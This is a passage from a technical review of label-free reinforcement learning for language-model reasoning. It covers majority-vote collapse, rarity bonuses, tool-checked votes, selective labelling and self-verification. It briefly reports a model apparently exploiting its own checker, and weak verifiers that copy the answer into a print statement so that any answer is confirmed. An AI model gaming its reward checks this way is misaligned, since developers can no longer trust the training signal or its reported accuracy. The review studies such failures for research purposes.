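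The boundaries depend on the reward. They are 0.36 and 0.77 for the majority vote among 16 responses without GRPO's normalization, and 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward in groups of the same size. TTRL's KL penalty has a weight of 0.001, less than 1/300 of the lower majority-vote boundary. The comparison is rough because this penalty pulls towards the starting model rather than towards equal probabilities, but the gap helps explain why such weak penalties have not prevented collapse. In this theory, raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the model converges but not whether it does.

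### A bonus for rare answers

A bonus can preserve variety without making all answers equally likely. Hwang and Hwang studied one that adds −c·ln(N/G) to the majority reward, where N is the number of responses in a group of G that give the same answer.

A group that has almost collapsed shows how large the bonus's coefficient c must be. In such a group, G − 1 responses give the leading answer and one gives another. The majority reward favours the leading answer by 1, while the bonus favours the lone response by c·ln(G − 1). The lone response therefore earns the higher total reward only if c is greater than 1/ln(G − 1).

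A bonus added after GRPO's normalization needs a larger coefficient. The standard deviation of the majority reward in this group is √(G − 1)/G, and dividing by it widens the leading answer's advantage from 1 to G/√(G − 1), which is about 3 for eight responses and 8 for 64. The division increases a bonus by the same factor only if the bonus is added first. When the model's answers are still spread out, the coefficient can be smaller than in this worst case, but it must still be two to three times the one that works before normalization. The table gives the thresholds for an unlimited number of possible answers.

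| Responses per group | Bonus before normalization | After, to keep answers spread | After, to undo a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.95 |

Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH500 problems, with eight responses per group. They used the true answers to choose problems so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on about half of them. The bonus had a coefficient of 0.6, which is above the threshold before normalization and well below it afterwards. The table shows percentages after 200 steps, averaged over five or six runs. A problem counts as collapsed if at least 95% of its readable answers are the same. This measure excludes problems that were nearly settled at the start or had too few readable answers.

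| Measure | Before training | No bonus | Bonus before normalization | Bonus after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed problems | 0 | 72.5 | 0.6 | 71.7 |
| Pass@1 | 35.4 | 48.1 | 36.5 | 48.7 |
| Pass@32 | 81.6 | 56.1 | 71.0 | 57.2 |
| Maj@32 | 53.7 | 50.4 | 51.8 | 50.0 |

The same bonus prevented collapse when the researchers added it before normalization but had almost no effect when they added it afterwards. In further runs, the threshold for preventing collapse was between 0.45 and 0.6 with the bonus added before normalization and between 1.2 and 1.8 with it added after, as the theory predicted. This is strong support, considering that the theory treats one problem at a time while the real model shares its parameters across all problems.

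The bonus eliminated nearly all of the gain in single-response accuracy. Training raised pass@1 by 12.7 points without the bonus, but by only 1.1 with it. Pass@32 was much higher with the bonus than without it, though still below the untrained model's. A stronger bonus made the tradeoff worse. With the bonus at 0.8, two runs averaged 76.2% in pass@32 but only 24.3% in pass@1, and a third stopped giving readable answers.

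EVOL-RL raised both measures, so increasing variety does not always reduce accuracy. However, Hwang and Hwang chose problems on which plain majority voting did not improve the vote, while Zhou and colleagues trained on whole benchmarks.

### Why exploration cannot promote a minority answer

Hwang and Hwang also prove a limit on any reward that treats all answers alike, meaning that swapping the names of two answers only swaps their rewards. Under such a reward, the average update on one problem never changes how the answers rank by probability.

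Suppose the answer 15 starts out more probable than 12. For 12 to overtake it, the two would first have to become equally probable. But answers with equal probability receive identical updates, so they would stay equal from then on. Running the same equations backwards shows that they must also have been equal before, which contradicts the starting point. Exploration can therefore keep 12 at 35% when it would otherwise have vanished, but it cannot make 12 more probable than 15.

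By the end of the MATH500 experiment, 14.7% of the wrong majority answers had become right with the bonus, compared with 9.9% without it. But 16.6% of the right majority answers had become wrong with the bonus, compared with 14.7% without it. With six runs per condition, neither difference was statistically reliable.

In practice, training can still change how the model ranks answers, through unlucky votes or, as in the majority run by Wilson and colleagues, through what the model learns from other problems. Exploration may help indirectly, by keeping the model sampling a correct answer until learning from other problems makes that answer more likely.

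### Which methods escape the limit?

RESTRAIN scores answers only by their vote counts, so it cannot detect a wrong majority from a single problem. It can reduce the harm from weak votes, assuming they are less reliable, but a strong wrong majority still gets the largest weight. Co-rewarding-II has the same limit because its teacher starts as a copy of the model and tends to produce the same answer. In both methods, any correction has to come from training on other problems.

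Co-rewarding-I can escape collapse when two wordings of a question produce different majority answers. This helps if rewording changes wrong answers more often than correct ones. A misreading caused by one phrase may disappear when the phrase changes, but an error caused by incorrect or missing knowledge probably will not. Even when the majorities differ, the method cannot determine which is right, and it trains the model on each wording using the other's majority answer as the label.

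EVOL-RL scores the reasoning as well as the answer, but its reward bands always place a wrong majority answer above a correct minority one. Its entropy bonus spreads probability over tokens rather than answers, so it might help an answer that the model can reach in many ways. That would favour the correct answer only if more lines of reasoning lead to it, which is also the assumption behind voting. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that EVOL-RL may never overturn a wrong majority.

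SCRL and DARE have the clearest way to avoid collapse, because they use token entropy to tell answers apart. Suppose that in the eight rollouts the average entropy is 0.22 nats for the responses ending in 12, 0.27 for those ending in 15 and 0.31 for the one ending in 20. SCRL assigns no positive or negative label to this group, so only its small entropy term remains. GRPO's normalization then scales that term up to full size, giving +1.18 to the correct responses, −0.45 to the wrong majority and −1.75 to the stray 20. SCRL therefore still trains the model when it assigns no labels, but it rewards confidence instead of agreement. If the entropies of 12 and 15 were swapped, the correct responses would get −0.62.

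DARE also favours 12 in this example if α is above about 0.3. But if all the answers had the same entropy u, its reward would be the vote share times 1 − α(1 − u), plus a constant. That factor is positive for any α up to 1, so the more common answer would earn more. GRPO's normalization would then remove the factor and the constant, leaving the same advantages as EMPO. So apart from dropping the rarest answers, DARE differs from EMPO only when the answers differ in confidence.

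Both methods therefore rely on the main assumption behind certainty-based rewards, that a model is more confident in its correct responses to a problem than in its wrong ones. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B's correct responses had lower average entropy on all four mathematics benchmarks they measured, for example 0.225 against 0.279 on the AMC. These averages pool different problems, so they are weak evidence about responses to the same problem. Hwang and Hwang tested the assumption more directly by using self-certainty to weight the votes among 32 responses to each of their 128 problems. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the plain vote, even though about half of the problems began with a wrong majority, which left plenty of room for improvement. The test used one small model, and self-certainty and entropy can rank responses differently, but the result suggests that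 confidence seldom identifies a correct minority.

If the wrong answer leads the vote, survives rewording and comes with confident reasoning, all of these rewards favour it.

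## What outside information can correct a wrong consensus?

A confident but wrong majority answer can have the same vote count and token probabilities as a correct one, so a reward computed only from those reinforces both. Correcting the mistake requires a signal that depends on the answer's content.

Such mistakes are common, and more so on harder problems. The table gives the share of problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote was wrong before training.

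| Benchmark | Wrong majorities (%) |
|---|---|
| MATH500 | 34 |
| AMC | 50 |
| AIME 2024 | 63 |

The MATH500 and AIME figures follow from the vote accuracies given earlier. The AMC figure comes from He and colleagues, who label it as the 2024 AIME, but the scores after training in the same comparison match those that Zuo and colleagues report for the AMC. Adding more votes made little difference. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the vote was right on 38.4% of problems with 32 responses and 37.3% with 1,024.

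### Weighting votes by a calculation

Running a program can provide evidence about whether an answer is correct, even without a label. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to TTRL in a method called T3RL. For each response, a second language model, the verifier, reads the problem and the response, then writes a short Python program that computes the answer. If the program's output matches the response's answer, the response counts as verified and gets ω votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and the rest of the training step is the same as in TTRL.

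The largest gain came with ω = 5, which counts each confirmed response as five votes. In the eight rollouts used earlier, the wrong answer 15 beats the correct answer 12 by four votes to three. If the program confirms one of the responses ending in 12, that answer wins by seven votes to four. But if the program also wrongly confirms one response ending in 15, then 15 wins by eight votes to seven.

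The prompt instructs the verifier to recompute the answer from the problem statement and to use the response only as a hint. The check is therefore a second attempt at the problem with a reliable calculator. It can catch arithmetic errors, but it will miss the mistake if both models misread the question in the same way.

Liao and colleagues trained five small models on the test questions, as in the original TTRL experiments. These are the results for three of them, in percent.

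| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | TTRL | 15.8 | 48.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | T3RL | 20.8 | 50.9 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | TTRL | 13.3 | 31.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | T3RL | 17.1 | 34.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | TTRL | 36.4 | 71.7 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | T3RL | 40.0 | 74.2 | 89.5 |

T3RL did better than TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and five points on the AIME is only one or two problems, so the consistency is more convincing than any single gain. The check also saved computation. With 16 responses per problem, T3RL brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 20.0% on the AIME using 60% fewer tokens than TTRL used with 64 responses, counting the verifier's tokens.

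The check probably left most wrong majorities in place. The weighted vote differed from the plain vote on 12.9% of MATH500 problems, 10.8% of AMC problems and 5.4% of AIME problems, far below the shares of wrong majorities in the first table. Some of those changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another.

### When the check is wrong

The verifier can write the wrong program, which the interpreter then runs as written. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier correctly judged 73.2% of responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Liao and colleagues therefore still give each unverified response one vote. Counting only verified responses was less reliable, because it discarded correct responses that the verifier failed to confirm.

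A weak enough verifier is worse than none. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model served as the verifier for another model of the same size, average accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain TTRL. The verifier often wrote code that would not run, and at other times it copied the response's answer into a print statement, which confirms any answer. Even if such false confirmations were spread at random, they would make the vote noisier. If a random half of 64 responses get five votes each and the rest get one, the result is about as reliable as a plain vote among 44.

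Logic puzzles allow a stricter check. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are different". The only solution is that A is a knave and B is a knight. The verifier turns the statements into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 tests whether the model's solution satisfies them. On puzzles with two characters, a small Qwen2.5 model scored 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after T3RL. The gain is much larger than in mathematics, probably because translating two sentences into constraints is easier than writing a program to solve a competition problem.

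### Which labels are worth buying?

Some problems have no such check, but a person could label a few of them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested whether wrong majority votes cause the collapse. They trained models on majority votes but used the true answers to give zero weight to every problem where the majority was wrong. Training remained stable, which is good evidence that the wrong labels drive the collapse, rather than self-training itself, even if the errors in those labels partly cancel out early in training.

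To choose which problems to label, Wang and colleagues define the corrective advantage gap. For each of the G responses in a group, take the advantage it gets from the vote and the advantage it would get from the true answer. The gap is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

gap = √( Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)² )

In the earlier group, the three correct responses get −1 from the vote and +1.29 from the true answer. The four responses ending in 15 get +1 and −0.77, and the one ending in 20 gets −1 and −0.77. The gap between the two sets of values is √(3 × 2.29² + 4 × 1.77² + 0.23²), or about 5.33.

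When both sets of advantages are nonzero, the gap equals √(2G(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the two rewards. With eight responses (G = 8), it ranges from 0 to 5.66. The table shows how it varies.

| Eight responses | Gap |
|---|---|
| Vote is right | 0 |
| All eight give the same wrong answer | 0 |
| Wrong answer wins, no response is correct, some disagree | 2.83 |
| Two votes for the winning wrong answer, one correct response | 4.41 |
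| Four votes for the winning wrong answer, three correct responses | 5.33 |
| Seven votes for the winning wrong answer, one correct response | 5.66 |

In the second row, a label is wasted because GRPO has no correct response to reinforce. In the third row, a label only cancels a harmful update, and dropping the problem would do the same without needing a label. Labels are most useful when a wrong answer dominates but the model still sometimes finds the right one.

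Wang and colleagues also relate the gap to the direction of the update. If the gradients of the eight responses were equally long and equally similar, the cosine between the vote's update and the true answer's update would be exactly 1 − gap²/(2G), or −0.77 in the earlier group. For real gradients, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the cosine, which becomes looser as the gradients' lengths and similarities become more uneven.

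### Predicting the gap before paying for the label

Computing the gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, estimates the gap with two small neural networks. The networks take as input the model's internal states, the lengths of its responses and the way its votes split. One predicts whether the vote is right, and the other predicts how many of the responses that lost the vote are correct, which gives the expected gap if the vote is wrong. Both networks are trained on the labels collected so far, which are also used to train the model.

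Each training step used 64 problems with eight responses each, and the budget allowed labels for 20% of the problems. A typical step for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models would go as follows.

1. CARE accepts the vote on the 16 problems where it looks most reliable, and scales down their advantages if the predicted reliability is low.
2. It buys labels for the 13 remaining problems with the largest expected gaps.
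3. It drops the other 35.

Training went through the DAPO problems twice, so a labeling budget of 20% at each step could cover up to 40% of the distinct problems.

The table gives average percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The "true gap" runs chose problems by the actual gap, which would be impossible in practice. These runs and the random ones both used votes for the remaining 80% of problems.

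| Model | Before | No labels (TTRL) | Random 20% | True gap, 20% | CARE, 20% | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems brought almost no benefit. CARE closed between 55% and 100% of the gap between no labels and full labelling. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 40% labelling budget was enough to match full labelling.

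Part of CARE's lead comes from dropping problems rather than choosing well which ones to label. When Wang and colleagues trained on only the labelled fifth and ignored the votes on the rest, random selection and the other selection rules all did better than before. CARE still beat most of these runs, but by less than in the table. A developer with a small labelling budget should therefore try training on the labelled problems alone first.

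The benefit was greater on knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to eight characters, where voting worked badly. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 12.4% before training, 9.4% after TTRL and 10.5% with random labels, but 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with full labelling. A common rule in active learning, the study of which examples to label, is to pick those on which the model is least certain. Labelling the questions with the most divided votes gave 29.8% with this model. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it gave 12.8%, compared with 29.6% for choosing questions at random. One likely reason is that this rule uses the labelling budget on questions with scattered votes and leaves confident wrong majorities uncorrected.

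These results cover models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues set the share of trusted votes by hand for each model and task.

### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 2, 5 and 8 and a target of 18, one solution is 2 × 5 + 8. A solution can take many attempts to find but only one calculation to check. He et al. used this puzzle to test whether a model can reward itself by checking its own answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. After the model wrote an expression, they prompted it again to judge whether the expression was correct and used its verdict as the reward.

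Both models reached much higher accuracy with this reward than with average log-probability, the confidence reward that He and colleagues call trajectory-level entropy. They also trained the models with exact scoring for comparison. On Countdown, exact scoring needs no answer key either, since a few lines of code can evaluate the expression. The experiment is therefore most informative about tasks that a model can check easily but nobody has written a program to check.

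Reward accuracy fell until about step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit its own checker. It then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising. The recovery alone is weak evidence that the checker was reliable, because the reward accuracy of a checker that approved everything would equal the share of correct answers and so rise whenever the model improved. But such a checker would give every response the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from it. The continued rise in solved puzzles suggests that the checker still distinguished some right answers from wrong ones.

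The wording of the checking prompt mattered for the weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which learned only with the longer of two prompts. The shorter prompt listed four conditions, such as using each number exactly once. The longer one also told the model not to look for its own solution and to reject anything that was not a valid expression before doing any arithmetic. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both prompts, improving from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. Its starting accuracy was higher than the base model's final accuracy.

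### Is a model's own check outside evidence?

He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward because it exploits the difference in difficulty between solving and checking. But the verdict comes from the model's own parameters, which training changes. If the model computes 7 × 8 as 54 in the solution, it can make the same mistake in the check.

The check adds a different computation. On Countdown, the rules in the prompt determine which answers are correct, so the model needs no further facts, and evaluating a short expression is much easier than finding it. But on an AIME problem, checking a bare numerical answer may require solving the problem again. Checking a historical date requires knowing the date, so the model is likely to repeat its original error. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less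 on independent evidence.

Liao and colleagues tested how much an independent checker matters by having each model write the code to check its own responses. The table shows AIME accuracy in percent.

| Model | No check (TTRL) | Own checking code | Another model's checking code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

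For two of the models, self-checking gave nearly the whole gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much more from a separate coding model than from self-checking, even though the coding model solved only 1.7% of AIME problems. The bottleneck appears to have been writing a correct program. Running the code also helped, because when the coding model judged Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses without running code, accuracy rose only to 18.3%, about half of the full gain. *T1* (Kang, 2026) also reports that external tools improve small models' ability to verify answers.

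### Program execution and proof checkers

An interpreter's output doesn't depend on the parameters of the model being trained. According to He and colleagues, Absolute Zero uses an interpreter to train a model on programming tasks without problems or solutions written by people. Running a program produces the reference answer, and tests determine the reward. For example, if a program sorts a list and removes duplicates, running it on 3, 1, 3 gives 1, 3, and the model can earn a reward for predicting that output. Unlike the vote in R-Zero, the output is correct for that program by definition. But the program may not do what a person wanted, and it can pass an incomplete set of tests while failing on other inputs.

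Some mathematics problems allow a similar check. He and colleagues describe LADDER, which trains a model to find indefinite integrals and tests its answers numerically. If the model proposes sin(x²) as the integral of 2x cos(x²), the change in sin(x²) between 0 and 1 is 0.841. A numerical estimate of the area under 2x cos(x²) over the same interval gives the same value. The wrong answer cos(x²) would give −0.460. A wrong answer could match the estimate on one interval by coincidence, but it is very unlikely to match on several.

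Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter still, because they verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. An invalid argument gets no reward, however many responses repeat it. AlphaProof, also described by He and colleagues, trained on millions of problems that a program had translated into formal statements. Translation is the weak point, as it is when a verifier writes Python. If the formal statement differs from the original problem, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. The model also still has to find a first valid proof, and a person may need years to find one that Lean can check in seconds.

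### Rewards from unlabelled text

Ordinary text can also provide a reward, because it already contains the next word. He et al. describe several such methods, including RLP, in which the model writes reasoning before predicting the next token and earns a reward based on how much the reasoning improves the prediction. Suppose a chemistry text states that a reaction releases 40 kilojoules per mole and then asks how much two moles release. If reasoning raises the model's probability for the printed answer, 80, from 0.2 to 0.6, the log-probability rises by ln 3, or about 1.10. He et al. argue that rewards of this kind can grow with the supply of text and aren't limited by what the model already knows. The text doesn't depend on the model's current answers, but it can be wrong, so reasoning that predicts a common misconception earns a reward wherever the text repeats it.
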